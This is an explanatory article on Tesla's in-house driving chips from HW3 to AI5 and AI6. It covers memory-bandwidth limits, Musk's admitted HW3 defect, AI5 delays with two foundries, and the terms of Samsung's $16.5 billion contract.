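# Tesla's in-house AI chips from Hardware 3 to AI5, and the Samsung agreement

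## Hardware 3 and AI4: how the first two chips work and where they run short

Tesla designs the chips that run its driver-assistance software, sold as Full Self-Driving (FSD). FSD in customers' cars is still "supervised", meaning that a driver has to watch the road, but Tesla has long promised an "unsupervised" version that doesn't require this. Hardware 3 (HW3), the first car computer with a Tesla-designed chip, reached customers in 2019 and is in about four million cars. Its successor, AI4, originally called Hardware 4, followed in 2023. The next two generations are AI5 and AI6, and Samsung agreed in July 2025 to make AI6 in Texas for $16.5 billion. Tesla renamed AI4, AI5 and AI6 as SI4, SI5 and SI6 in November 2026, though press reports the following month still used the older names.

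These chips mainly do inference, which means running a neural network that has already been trained. The network turns an input, such as a camera picture, into an output, such as the positions of lanes and vehicles, by multiplying and adding a very large number of values. Some of these values come from the picture. The others, called weights, are set during training in a data centre and stay the same from one picture to the next until Tesla updates the car's software.

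WikiChip's reference page *FSD Chip* describes how HW3 turns camera images into driving commands. Eight external cameras send images to the chip, where an image signal processor reduces noise and brings out detail in very bright and very dark areas. Neural networks then run on the processed images. Ordinary processor cores combine the networks' output with radar, GPS, maps and readings from the wheels and steering to plan in detail what the car should do next. A small safety processor checks the plan before any command goes to the car's controls. Sensor readings then confirm whether the car responded as intended, and the loop repeats many times a second.

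### Why Tesla left Nvidia

Analytics India Magazine reported that Teslas built from October 2016 carried a computer based on Nvidia's DRIVE PX 2 platform. Tesla was already working on a replacement. According to WikiChip, it had formed a design team under Jim Keller and Pete Bannon in February 2016 because it found no product on the market that fitted its problem.

Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues, the engineers who led the work on the chip, set out their goals in slides for the Hot Chips conference in August 2019. The chip had to meet only Tesla's requirements, so Tesla could leave out the features of a general-purpose processor that take up silicon and power but that a car never uses. The computer had to fit into cars already on the road, which meant using the same connectors and the same slot behind the glove compartment, and drawing less than 100 watts. The parts also had to be cheap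 enough for Tesla to include two of every important one.

The team went from architecture to tape-out, the handover of a finished design for manufacture, in 14 months. Working samples came back in December 2017, according to WikiChip, and after a round of changes the chip entered full production in July 2018. Tesla began shipping it in the Model S and Model X in March 2019 and in the Model 3 in April. It presented the chip to investors at Autonomy Day on 22 April 2019.

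Nvidia objected to Tesla's comparison in *Tesla Raises the Bar for Self-Driving Carmakers*. It pointed out that Tesla had compared its own two-chip computer, at 144 trillion operations per second (TOPS), with a single Xavier chip, which Nvidia sold for driver assistance, and had given Xavier's speed as 21 TOPS when it was 30. Nvidia instead compared Tesla's computer with its own Pegasus computer, at 320 TOPS. The correction is fair on peak speed but doesn't address Tesla's other constraints. A faster computer was no use to Tesla if it exceeded the 100-watt limit or didn't fit the slot.

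### Inside HW3

An HW3 computer holds two identical chips. Each has its own power supply, memory and copy of the operating system, and both receive video from all the cameras. According to WikiChip, each chip works out a plan for the car independently, and the car acts only when the two plans agree. If a chip, a power supply or a camera feed fails, the rest can keep working. The second chip was therefore there for safety, and each plan used less computing than the 144 TOPS in Tesla's publicity suggests.

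Samsung made the chip in Austin, Texas, on a 14-nanometre (nm) process node. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean denser circuits. Denser nodes existed in 2018, but 14 nm was cheaper, and Tesla could license the ready-made circuit designs it wanted for that node. The chip has about six billion transistors on 260 square millimetres of silicon. It includes twelve ordinary processor cores and a modest graphics processor, but two neural accelerators, which Tesla designed itself, set it apart.

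Bannon and colleagues took as their starting point a count of what a typical image-recognition network does. In their example, 99.7% of the operations were multiply-accumulates: multiply two numbers, then add the result to a running total. Each accelerator is therefore mostly a square grid of units that do that and nothing else, 96 across and 96 down. The peak speed follows directly. The grid has 96 × 96 = 9,216 units, each of which does two operations (one multiplication, one addition) per tick of a clock that runs at 2 billion ticks a second:

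96 × 96 × 2 × 2,000,000,000 ≈ 36.9 trillion operations per second

The slides list the same grid and clock, with a speed of 36.8 TOPS per accelerator. Two accelerators give each chip about 74 TOPS, above the design goal of 50, and four give the computer about 147. (Rounding each accelerator down to 36 TOPS gives Tesla's figure of 144.) Talpes, Gorti and colleagues (2020) later described the design in the journal *IEEE Micro*.

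The multiplications use 8-bit whole numbers, which are much less precise than the numbers commonly used in training. Tesla chose them mainly to save power. According to WikiChip, adding two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes roughly nine times the energy of adding two 32-bit whole numbers.

The grid's square shape also saves energy by reducing data movement. Most networks of the time were convolutional, meaning they slide the same small set of weights across the whole picture to detect the same pattern anywhere in it. The accelerator takes 96 positions in the picture and 96 patterns at once and combines every position with every pattern. It fetches 96 values of each kind and uses each one 96 times, for a total of 9,216 multiplications.

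The accelerator reads those numbers from 32 megabytes of SRAM, fast memory on the chip right beside the grid. On every tick it can read 256 bytes of picture data and 128 bytes of weights. At 2 billion ticks a second, that makes 768 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for one accelerator and about 1,540 for the pair.

SRAM takes up a lot of silicon, so anything that doesn't fit in it has to go in separate memory chips on the circuit board. HW3 uses LPDDR4, a low-power type of DRAM found in phones and laptops, with up to 8 gigabytes per chip. The connection is 128 bits wide and each wire carries 4.266 billion bits a second, for a total memory bandwidth of 68.3 GB/s. That is less than a twentieth of what the two accelerators can draw from their SRAM. WikiChip calls the arrangement relatively low-cost and conventional. Bannon and colleagues knew about the gap and designed the chip to account for it,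 with "Eliminate DRAM reads/writes" among their principles.

By Tesla's own figures, the whole HW3 computer drew 72 watts with the full software running, including 15 watts for the neural accelerators. Its Nvidia-based predecessor, HW2.5, drew 57 watts, but HW3 processed 21 times as many frames per second on the same software. The slides give HW3's relative cost as 0.8, evidently compared with HW2.5.

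### AI4

Tesla has never presented AI4 in as much detail as HW3, and the public figures are less complete. The computer again has two main chips. On an earnings call in April 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said each chip has 16 gigabytes of memory and announced a revision, AI4 Plus, that would double it. Electrek's *Tesla announces HW4 Plus with doubled memory* adds that Samsung makes the chip on a 7 nm process and that the memory is GDDR6, a type developed for graphics cards, which is faster than LPDDR4 and uses more power. Electrek, an electric-car news site, does not attribute either detail to Tesla or to a teardown.

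Sources disagree about AI4's memory bandwidth. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026), a German news report, gives 224 GB/s, while Electrek's earlier article gives "approximately 384". The lower figure is easier to explain. A 128-bit connection, the same width as HW3's, to GDDR6 memory running at 14 billion bits a second per wire would deliver exactly 224 GB/s, so this looks like the theoretical peak for one chip. It also fits Musk's later remark that the design gap between the two generations was a factor of three. HW3's bandwidth is 68 GB/s, so the gap would be 3.3 times with the lower figure and 5.6 times with the higher one.

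| | HW3 | AI4 |
|---|---|---|
| First in cars | 2019 | 2023 |
| Manufacturer and node | Samsung, 14 nm | Samsung, 7 nm (Electrek) |
| Main chips per computer | 2 | 2 |
| External memory type | LPDDR4 | GDDR6 (Electrek) |
| External memory per chip | up to 8 GB | 16 GB (Musk) |
| Peak bandwidth | 68 GB/s per chip (Tesla) | 224 GB/s (WinFuture); about 384 GB/s (Electrek) |

The cameras changed too, and Notebookcheck's *Tesla to retrofit HW3 cars with AI4 computer and cameras* reported that Musk had confirmed an HW3 car would need new cameras along with the new computer. Tesla moved between the generations gradually. Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Amends for Teslas Lacking the Ability to Self-Drive* (2026) puts the end of HW3 in early 2023, but WinFuture reports that Tesla's German factory at Grünheide kept installing it until spring 2024.

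### How a chip runs out of bandwidth with arithmetic to spare

On the April 2026 call, Musk conceded that HW3 "simply does not have the capability to achieve unsupervised FSD" and identified memory bandwidth as the "chokepoint", as the Miami Herald reported from the transcript. Bandwidth matters because each chip can reach its peak of 74 TOPS only if numbers arrive at the grid as fast as the grid can process them.

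Each accelerator's 32 megabytes of SRAM can hold about 33 million 8-bit weights, or fewer once intermediate results take up some of the space. A network of that size can stay on the chip, and external memory hardly matters. A network with a billion weights takes up a gigabyte, about thirty times the SRAM of one accelerator, so most of its weights have to be loaded from external memory on every pass and then overwritten by the next weights.

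That puts a ceiling on speed which has nothing to do with arithmetic. If each pass of the network reads W gigabytes of weights from external memory, and the memory delivers B gigabytes per second, then

passes per second ≤ B / W

For a network with W = 1 GB, HW3's published 68 GB/s allows at most 68 passes a second, or one every 15 milliseconds. AI4's 224 GB/s allows 224, or one every 4.5 milliseconds. At 28 GB/s, a figure discussed below, the limit is 28 passes a second, or one every 36 milliseconds, too slow for video at 30 frames a second. One gigabyte is an illustrative size, not the size of Tesla's networks, but the proportions hold for any W. The real limits are somewhat lower because the processor cores and the incoming video use the same memory.

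Data centres reduce the problem by batching: they collect many users' requests, fetch each weight once and apply it to all of them. A car can't delay processing one camera image until more arrive, so Tesla's engineers designed for a batch size of one. WikiChip Fuse's *Inside Tesla's Neural Processor In The FSD Chip* gives safety as the reason.

The remaining option is to use each weight many times within a single picture. One HW3 chip can do about 37 trillion multiply-accumulates a second (half of 74 TOPS, since each counts as two operations), while its memory can deliver 68 billion one-byte weights a second. To keep the arithmetic units busy, each weight must therefore be used in about 540 multiply-accumulates. A convolutional layer easily exceeds this when the picture is large, because it applies the same weight at every position, and even a coarse grid of 80 by 60 has 4,800 positions.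 Deeper layers work on smaller grids, and below about 23 by 23 positions some of the arithmetic units sit idle. At 28 GB/s, the threshold rises to about 1,300 uses, or a grid of 36 by 36. In a layer that uses each weight only once per pass, the chip would reach about 0.2% of its peak speed even with the full 68 GB/s.

So HW3 suited the networks its designers had in 2016 and 2017, and its published bandwidth was a reasonable compromise for them. Software cannot raise the bandwidth, B, but engineers can still fit newer software onto the chip by reducing W, either by using fewer weights or by storing them at lower precision. Tesla's FSD v14 Lite for HW3 cars is a reduced version of what AI4 runs.

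### Musk's explanation of 3 December 2026

Musk had said in April that HW3 had one eighth of AI4's memory bandwidth, but the published figures put it at nearly a third. An owner asked about HW3's low bandwidth at Tesla's annual shareholder meeting in Texas on 3 December 2026. Musk replied that HW3's effective bandwidth was about an eighth of AI4's, although the design had called for a third, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026). He blamed third-party intellectual property in the chip's network controller and likened the problem to a hardware defect. Wietlisbach (2026), in *Musk gibt Chip-Defekt bei vier Millionen Teslas zu*, described this as the first time Musk had admitted to a hardware fault in these cars.

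The press accounts of Musk's answer are secondhand. WinFuture quotes him through Electrek, and *Tesla HW3* (Schock, 2026) relies on the sites teslamag.de and Not a Tesla App. The two accounts agree on both ratios and on the controller.

An eighth of 224 GB/s is 28 GB/s, which is 41% of the 68 GB/s that Tesla published in 2019. Electrek did this calculation, and other outlets have repeated the result as the chip's real bandwidth, but it is inferred from a spoken, rounded ratio, and Tesla has published no such measurement. If "about an eighth" covers anything from 1/7.5 to 1/8.5, HW3's bandwidth is between 26 and 30 GB/s. If AI4's bandwidth were 384 GB/s, HW3's would be 48 GB/s. If Musk was comparing what both chips achieve in practice, HW3's figure is below 28 GB/s, because AI4 won't sustain its theoretical peak either. The proportional loss is more certain than the figure in GB/s. HW3 should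 have had a third of AI4's bandwidth and has an eighth, so it gets 37.5% of what its designers intended, whatever AI4's own figure is.

"Network" here almost certainly means the wiring inside the chip that carries data between its blocks, including between the neural accelerators and the memory. A fault there could plausibly do what Musk described. External memory takes time to return data, so a chip keeps data flowing by having many requests open at once. If each request takes 100 nanoseconds, the chip needs 6,800 bytes' worth of requests open at any moment to sustain 68 GB/s. If a flaw in the controller limited it to 2,800 bytes, the rate would drop to 28 GB/s, even though the memory could deliver more. The reports of the meeting don't explain the mechanism, so this example only illustrates how such a fault can work.

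The 2019 slides partly support the explanation. Bannon and colleagues divided the chip into the neural accelerator, which Tesla designed, and "proven industry IPs for standard functions", which were circuit designs from other companies and included the memory controller and the on-chip interconnect. Musk was therefore right that this kind of circuitry came from outside. The slides also show that Tesla chose to use it to finish quickly, and they don't indicate a fault. Tesla's 2019 benchmarks might not have exposed one either, because convolutional networks that used each weight thousands of times could run 21 times faster even with slow external memory.

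Some shortfall from the theoretical peak bandwidth is expected, because all external memory loses time refreshing its contents and switching between rows. But reading weights in long unbroken runs is about the easiest work for memory, so a loss of around 60% would be hard to explain by these delays alone.

Musk didn't name the supplier or say when Tesla found the fault. The date matters more. Tesla revised the chip once before mass production, between December 2017 and April 2018, and kept installing it for years afterwards. If it found the fault in 2018 rather than 2025, it knew about the problem when it gave buyers its later assurances. Neither WinFuture nor IT之家 cites an outside engineer who has tested the explanation. Anyone who can run their own code on an HW3 board could easily test it by timing a long read from the board's memory and checking whether the speed is closer to 68 GB/s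 or 28 GB/s.

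## AI5: design changes, delays and two manufacturers

Musk introduced AI5 to Tesla's shareholders in June 2024 as the next computer for its cars. He promised about ten times the power of the existing hardware and said it would be in cars in the second half of 2025, according to a later Electrek report. By December 2026, Tesla had not put AI5 in any customer's car, and Musk was telling buyers that new cars would continue to use AI4.

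### The schedule

Musk called the AI5 design finished in July 2025, but Tesla was still working on it that autumn. TrendForce (2025), a Taiwanese research firm, reported a design review in September. On the October earnings call, Musk said he had spent every weekend for months with the AI5 team, according to Teslarati's live coverage. In January 2026 he called the design "almost done". Musk may have meant in July that the architecture was finished. The architecture is the plan of which blocks the chip contains, and it comes many months before the layout of the chip's transistors and wires.

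Musk announced the tape-out on 15 April 2026 and posted a photograph of a finished chip. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk demonstrates first sample of Tesla AI5 processor* pointed out that a newly taped-out design could not yet exist as a finished chip, because tape-out comes before manufacture. The chip was marked "KR 2613", which suggests packaging in the 13th week of 2026, at the end of March. Wafers on advanced nodes usually take two months or more to make, so Tesla must have handed over at least one version of the design around January.

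A second tape-out followed. In July, James Kim, a principal engineer at Samsung's foundry, wrote on LinkedIn that "the Tesla-Samsung AI5 chip has reached tape-out", then deleted the post after Korean media picked it up (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*). On Tesla's earnings call later that month, Musk said he expected volume production around the middle of 2027 (황, 2026, *테슬라, AI5 칩 내년 중반 양산⋯삼성 파운드리 반등 기대감*).

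| Date | Musk's statement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | In cars in the second half of 2025 | In no customer's car by December 2026 |
| July 2025 | Design finished | "Almost done" in January 2026 |
| November 2025 | Samples and a few units in 2026, volume in 2027 | Earliest known sample dates from March 2026 |
| April 2026 | Tape-out complete | Samsung engineer reported a tape-out of Samsung's version in July |
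| July 2026 | Volume production around mid-2027 | Reports of prototype production from September 2026 |

Volume production has not begun, despite some headlines. Design & Reuse's *Samsung Starts 2nm AI5 Chip Production for Tesla FSD and Optimus*, published on 21 September 2026, refers only to "prototype production" in its text and cites an account on X. cnBeta's *马斯克先将特斯拉AI5芯片内存砍半 随后又上调至96GB*, a Chinese technology report from early October 2026, also describes the work at Samsung's factory in Taylor, Texas, as trial production, with mass production due in 2027. A chip taped out in July should be at about this stage. According to Electrek's *Samsung's Texas fab enters production for Tesla's AI5 chip on 2nm*, the foundry makes the masks and first wafers after tape-out, and the customer then tests engineering samples before approving mass production.

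HW3 went from its first working samples to full production in seven months, including a revision. AI5 will take about 15 months if Tesla keeps to its mid-2027 schedule. Cars with AI5 would come later, because Musk wants a stock of several hundred thousand finished boards at the factory before any car production line changes over. Tesla built about 1.65 million cars in 2025, so 300,000 boards would be enough for nine or ten weeks of production at that rate.

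### What Tesla removed to make the chip smaller

Musk said in October 2025 that AI5 would fit in half the reticle limit, the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure. That limit is 26 by 33 millimetres, or 858 square millimetres, so AI5 could measure up to about 430 square millimetres, compared with 260 for HW3.

Staying within half a reticle means that the machine prints two chips per exposure. Smaller chips are also less likely to contain a defect. In the simplest model, the share of chips that work is

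yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. With 0.1 defects per square centimetre, an illustrative figure, 65% of half-reticle chips would work and 42% of full-reticle ones. Each wafer would then give about three times as many good chips, which matters a great deal for a part that Musk expects to be among the most produced AI chips ever.

Tesla made room on the chip by removing the graphics processor and the image signal processor, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Without an image signal processor, either the cameras have to clean up the pictures or the neural networks have to handle raw sensor readings, which they can learn to do. The neural accelerators can take over much of the parallel arithmetic that a graphics processor would do. A company that sells chips to many carmakers could hardly drop either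 block, because some customers' software would depend on it, but Tesla only has to support its own software.

Musk said the deletions also left a good margin for the wiring between the memory and the accelerators, processor cores and other blocks. Connections to external memory leave a chip along its edges, so a small chip with a wide memory connection has little spare room there.

### Twelve memory packages and the October cut

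The chip in Musk's photograph sits among 12 packages of ordinary DRAM from SK hynix, a Korean memory maker. Nvidia's data-centre chips instead use high-bandwidth memory, which stacks DRAM dies beside the processor and is much faster and more expensive.

Tom's Hardware guessed that the packages were GDDR6 or GDDR7, with a combined connection 384 bits wide, and worked out a bandwidth of 768 to 1,536 GB/s. Other outlets have repeated the range, but Musk has since said that AI5 uses LPDDR5, which is slower. LPDDR5 packages commonly have 32-bit or 64-bit connections, and each wire carries between 6.4 billion bits a second and, in the later LPDDR5X version, about 9.6 billion. Twelve of them would deliver somewhere between

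12 × 32 × 6.4 ÷ 8 ≈ 307 GB/s

and

12 × 64 × 9.6 ÷ 8 ≈ 922 GB/s

or 1.4 to 4.1 times the 224 GB/s that WinFuture gives for AI4. Tesla has published neither the width nor the speed.

On 1 October 2026 Musk said that Tesla had halved AI5's planned memory from 144 gigabytes to 72, as the Chinese financial newswire Cailian Press (财联社) reported in *马斯克：将特斯拉AI5芯片的RAM减少了一半* (2026). He attributed the cut to cost and the need to secure enough parts for Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, during a memory shortage. He expected a minimal effect on the robot's performance. On 2 October he raised the figure to 96 gigabytes because Tesla would otherwise have been the only company buying the lowest-density version of LPDDR5, according to cnBeta.

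Bandwidth probably won't change. Spread over 12 packages, 144 gigabytes is 12 per package, 72 is 6 and 96 is 8. Tesla can therefore reduce the memory by using 12 lower-capacity packages with the same connections. Only removing packages would reduce the bandwidth.

Musk's expectation about performance is plausible for the same reason. Even at 922 GB/s, reading all 96 gigabytes once takes about a tenth of a second, so a robot that has to react faster can't read the whole memory on every pass. The cut does reduce the size of the largest network the chip can hold from about 144 billion 8-bit weights to 96 billion. The memory maker Micron has estimated that a humanoid robot might need around 200 gigabytes by the end of the decade, although Micron would gain from selling that memory.

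### What "40 times better" refers to

On the October 2025 call Musk said that AI5 would be 40 times better than AI4 "by some metrics". The two metrics he has quantified show much smaller gains. IT之家's *特斯拉AI4.5芯片有望明年推出，马斯克称内存太贵，从32GB降到24GB* (2026) reports that at the All-In summit he gave figures of nine times the memory and eight times the computing power. The memory figure is also out of date, because it matches the 144 gigabytes that Tesla first planned. The later figure of 96 gigabytes is six times AI4's 16.

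His figure for computing power has varied too. The most recent is about 10 times AI4's, reported in EconoTimes' *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Will Deliver About 10 Times AI4's Raw*. Faisal (2026), in *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car*, also cites a claim of roughly 12 times. An early unconfirmed report, TrendForce's *Tesla Reportedly Taps TSMC's 3nm for HW5 Chip*, gave 2,000 to 2,500 TOPS, four to five times AI4's speed. Tesla has not published a peak speed for AI5.

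A factor of 40 could be real for a single operation. If AI4 needs 40 steps to calculate some function and AI5 has a circuit that does it in one, AI5 is 40 times faster at that function. The effect on a whole network depends on how much of the running time the function takes up. Suppose it takes 20% of the time on AI4, and AI5 does everything else eight times faster. The overall gain is then

1 ÷ (0.20/40 + 0.80/8) ≈ 9.5

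So a 40-fold gain on one operation is compatible with a network that runs about ten times faster, and even that assumes the weights arrive from memory in time. A network limited by memory bandwidth would speed up only as much as the bandwidth does, which is 1.4 to 4.1 times on the estimate above.

The comparisons with Nvidia are less well supported. TrendForce relayed the claim that one AI5 matches Hopper, Nvidia's 2022 generation of data-centre chips, and that two approach Blackwell, the 2024 generation. *Tesla doubles down on custom AI chips* (Lee, 2026) reported Musk's claim of two to three times Nvidia's performance per watt at around 10% of the cost. These claims all come from Musk or earlier press reports, and cnBeta warns that no independent benchmarks have confirmed them.

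AI5 could plausibly match Hopper at low-precision arithmetic on networks that reuse each weight many times. It is unlikely to do so where memory bandwidth limits speed, because the H100, the best-known Hopper chip, has a bandwidth of about 3,350 GB/s, more than three times the upper estimate for AI5. The cost claim is easier to believe because Nvidia sells its chips at a large profit. Even if the two chips were identical, Tesla's production cost would be well below Nvidia's price.

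### One design, two physical chips

In July 2025 Musk named TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the foundry industry, as the maker of AI5, while Samsung was to make AI6. By the October call he had changed the plan so that both companies would focus on AI5 first. In November TrendForce (2025), citing the Korean outlet The Bell, reported that TSMC would use its 3 nm N3E process in Arizona and Samsung would use a 2 nm process in Taylor.

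Musk has said that the foundries produce slightly different versions because "they translate designs to physical form differently". Engineers first describe a chip's logic, meaning the values it stores and what it does with them on each tick of the clock. This description can be the same for both foundries. Software turns it into many millions of small standard circuits, places them on the silicon and routes the wires between them. Each foundry has its own standard circuits, on-chip memory blocks and rules for how close together wires may run, so the engineers have to repeat the placement, routing and timing checks for the second foundry, which also needs its own masks.

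The two versions of AI5 even use different types of transistor, according to Jin (2026) in *Новейшие чипы Tesla, которые должны превзойти все ожидания, выпускаются Samsung и TSMC*. TSMC's version uses FinFETs, in which the gate that switches the current wraps around three sides of an upright fin of silicon. Samsung's uses gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel completely and so controls leakage better. This may give the two chips different costs and characteristics. The "2 nm" and "3 nm" labels are each company's own, so they don't show that Samsung's version will be faster.

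Jin puts TSMC's version about a quarter ahead, which matches the gap between Musk's announcement in April and Kim's post in July. But the design of the photographed chip must have gone to the factory around January, so if TSMC made it, the lead was closer to two quarters. Electrek instead read "KR" as a sign that Samsung had made the chip in Korea, months before the tape-out that Kim announced. The letters may show only where the chip was packaged, or Samsung may have made an early version and then taped out a revised one for Taylor.

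Tesla's main gain from a second supplier is capacity. SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* argues that TSMC's technical lead matters less to customers who can't get enough wafers, and lists AI5 among the projects Samsung has won. The shortage already affects AI5. *Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Global Unichip, the TSMC affiliate handling TSMC's version, is likely to give its limited 3 nm supply to large cloud customers first, which could push large-scale use in cars to 2028. Having a second supplier also strengthens Tesla's position in price negotiations. Musk said on the October call that he wants an oversupply of AI5 chips so that the surplus can go into data centres, according to VectorShift's *2025 q3 summary*.

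In return, Tesla has to do the physical design and testing twice. Both versions must give the same results from the same software, and the cooling and power supply have to suit whichever runs hotter. Tesla also has to set a speed that the slower version can reach, or manage two grades of computer. A timing fault may appear in only one version, so Tesla can't rely on tests of TSMC's chip to approve Samsung's. Memory interfaces, which chip designers often license from other companies, need a separate version for each process. A fault in licensed circuitry can be costly, as it was in HW3. Validation is more demanding for a car than for a data centre because a failure in a car can kill someone.

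### Robots first, while cars stay on AI4

A week after announcing the tape-out, Musk told investors that AI5 would go first to Optimus and Tesla's data centres. Tesla North's *Tesla Shifts AI5 Focus to Optimus and Data Centres* reports his reasoning that cars have no immediate need for AI5 because AI4 can already achieve unsupervised driving at well above human safety levels. He expected cars to switch eventually, once AI4 was so old that Tesla was keeping a production line open just for it. In November 2026 he was more definite, telling an owner on X, "It's going to Optimus. Cars will remain at AI4."

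Musk announced an interim version, AI4 Plus, with 32 gigabytes of memory per chip (64 in total) and about 10% more computing power and bandwidth. Production was due to start around mid-2027, once Samsung had made the changes. Musk later called it AI4.5. Electrek had already used that name in January 2026 for an unannounced computer in new Model Ys that appeared to have three chips.

In November Musk cut the planned memory to 24 gigabytes per chip because of high prices, and said that 32 would be hard to use anyway, given the bandwidth. He was right about the bandwidth, because at 224 GB/s and 30 camera frames a second, a chip can read only about 7.5 gigabytes per frame, less than half of the 16 gigabytes that AI4 already has.

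About ten days later, on 2 December, The Information's *Tesla Cancels AI Chip for Vehicles* reported that Musk had scrapped the chip, citing two people familiar with the matter. Tesla hasn't confirmed this. According to *Tesla Scraps AI4.5 Self-Driving Chip as Memory Squeeze Bites* (Faisal, 2026), Tesla had moved the design to LPDDR5X to save energy, and the chip then couldn't move data fast enough. That is credible, because LPDDR5X at 9.6 billion bits a second per wire delivers 154 GB/s on a 128-bit connection, almost a third less than AI4's 224 GB/s. Tesla would have needed a considerably wider connection to match AI4, let alone beat it by 10%.

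Faisal reports that Tesla is now considering simpler, lower-power versions of AI5 and AI6 for cars, because the existing designs draw enough power to reduce driving range. An extra 300 watts at an average of 30 miles an hour uses 10 watt-hours a mile, about 4% of what a Model 3 consumes. IT之家's *消息称因内存带宽问题，特斯拉取消AI4.5车载AI芯片* (2026) adds that the chips may need extra safeguards to meet the stricter safety requirements of cars.

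All this makes Musk's claim that AI4 is enough more important. He has said that it can make driving two to three times safer than a human driver. According to Electrek, Tesla told a bank in August 2026 that AI4 could run both FSD v15 and unsupervised driving. By October 2025, Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had covered more than 250,000 miles with nobody in the driver's seat, although Musk was still only predicting an end to safety staff in parts of the city. That distance is far too short to establish a safety record, because American drivers have a police-reported crash roughly once every half a million miles.

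Electrek replied that Tesla had said the same of HW3, which it sold from 2019 as having all the hardware needed for full self-driving. Musk also has a commercial reason to tell buyers not to wait for a better computer, and Electrek asked why Tesla would plan an upgrade to hardware that was already sufficient. Musk answered that AI4 would need a newer generation of memory, and his later willingness to give up a quarter of the added chip's capacity suggests that he didn't think driving depended on it. Olivier (2026), in *Tesla : malgré des puces à bout de souffle, le FSD v15*, was impressed by the new software but cautioned that the cars' computing capacity has a limit.

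Tesla declared HW3 sufficient before it had software that could drive unsupervised, so it couldn't know how large the networks would have to be. It is in a similar position with AI4. Musk called FSD v14.3 the "last piece of the puzzle" in April 2026, but four months later Tesla was presenting v15 as the version that would drive unsupervised, and its customers still had to watch the road. The two cases differ in that AI4 has about eight times HW3's effective bandwidth, and Musk now attributes much of HW3's shortfall to a fault.

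## The Samsung agreement of July 2025 and AI6

Samsung signed its contract with Tesla in July 2025, before Musk gave it a share of AI5 production. Musk said the contract was for AI6, which Samsung has yet to produce.

### The contract

Samsung's *Single Sale and Supply Contract* (2025), the notice it filed for investors on 28 July, gives the value as 22.76 trillion won and the customer as a "Large global company". According to the filing, the contract took effect on 24 July and the companies signed it on 26 July; press reports give one or the other as the start date. The contract runs until 31 December 2033, with no advance payment. Its value equals 7.6% of Samsung's 2024 revenue, which includes sales of phones, televisions and memory chips.

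Three days later Samsung filed an update that named Tesla, which had agreed to be identified. The update also converted the contract's value at 1,376 won to the dollar, which gives exactly $16,544,160,000. The companies probably set the price in dollars, because a price agreed in won would be unlikely to convert so neatly. The main terms stay confidential until the contract ends. Samsung warned investors that the value and the period may change, including through early termination.

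Neither version mentions a chip, a factory or a process node, although Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung Foundry bags $16.5B contract with Tesla* (2025) described the filing as covering 2 nm chips. Those details came from Musk. Before Samsung named its customer, he posted on X that it was Tesla and that Samsung's new factory in Taylor, Texas, would make AI6. He called the $16.5 billion a bare minimum and said Samsung had agreed to let Tesla help make production more efficient. Of these claims, the filing supports only that Tesla is the customer. It says the contract's value may vary, so the value could fall as well as rise.

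The contract lasts about 8.4 years, so its average value is

$16.54 billion ÷ 8.44 ≈ $1.96 billion a year

or about 0.9% of Samsung's 2024 revenue. Payments will be uneven, because Tesla has little to buy until production starts. If AI6 reaches volume at the beginning of 2028, most of the money falls in six years, at about $2.8 billion a year.

The number of chips can't be worked out from these figures because the price per chip is secret. The contract would buy 165 million chips at $100 each, or 33 million at $500. Foundries often charge by the wafer, in which case the number of working chips depends on the yield. Some of the money may also pay for masks, packaging or engineering.

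### Why both companies wanted it

Samsung's foundry business needed customers. Financial News, a Korean newspaper, reported that the business was running deficits in the trillions of won, and Korea JoongAng Daily described a long shortage of orders for advanced chips. *Samsung wins 23 trillion-won chip deal with Tesla* (Choi, 2025) reported that the contract was the largest Samsung's chip division had ever signed with a single client.

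The shortage of customers was most visible at Taylor. Samsung announced the factory in 2021 and planned to open it in the second half of 2024, but slowed the work when orders didn't arrive. An advanced factory costs nearly as much to run half empty as full, since most of the expense is in the building and machines. Engineers also need volume to raise the yield, because they find the causes of defects by examining large numbers of wafers. A foundry with few customers therefore raises its yield slowly, and the low yield puts off new customers. A large order that runs for years can break this cycle by keeping the factory busy.

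Tesla wanted advanced chip production in the United States and an alternative to TSMC. Samsung had already made its HW3 and AI4 chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Musk confirms Tesla AI5 and AI6 will be made at both Samsung*, Musk also considered the equipment at Samsung's Taylor factory slightly more advanced than TSMC's in Arizona. The factory was empty and Tesla would be its first major customer, so Tesla could expect more attention and more influence over the production line than TSMC would give a carmaker.

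Because of these motives, a contract of this size was poor evidence that Samsung's manufacturing had improved. Hutcheson (2025), in *Samsung and Tesla’s $16.5B Deal*, an analysis for the research firm TechInsights, called the deal a vote of confidence but argued that Samsung's difficulties with advanced processes weren't over. Korean press estimates at the time put its 2 nm yield at around 40%, compared with 60% or more for TSMC. The deal also couldn't soon help Tesla's car sales or the robotaxi service it had launched in Austin a month earlier, because AI6 was two generations ahead of the computer in its cars.

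### Yields and the Taylor factory since then

Samsung has not published its 2 nm yield. In July 2026, IT之家's *称三星已完成特斯拉AI5芯片流片，将采用2nm工艺在得州工厂量产* reported a market view that the yield had passed 60%, and cited Samsung's 2 nm tape-out of AI5 as further support. The tape-out is weak evidence, because the yield becomes known only when the factory makes the chip.

The 60% also means little without the size of the chip. Suppose it refers to a phone processor of 1.2 square centimetres. In the simple yield model used above for AI5, the defect density is then

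D = −ln(0.60) ÷ 1.2 ≈ 0.43 per square centimetre

and a chip of 4.3 square centimetres, the most that Musk's half-reticle limit allows for AI5, would have a yield of

e^(−4.3 × 0.43) ≈ 16%

If the 60% instead refers to a chip as large as that, Samsung's process is working well. Spare circuits can make some faulty chips usable, so the real gap would be smaller, but a yield that is acceptable for a phone maker could still be far too low for Tesla.

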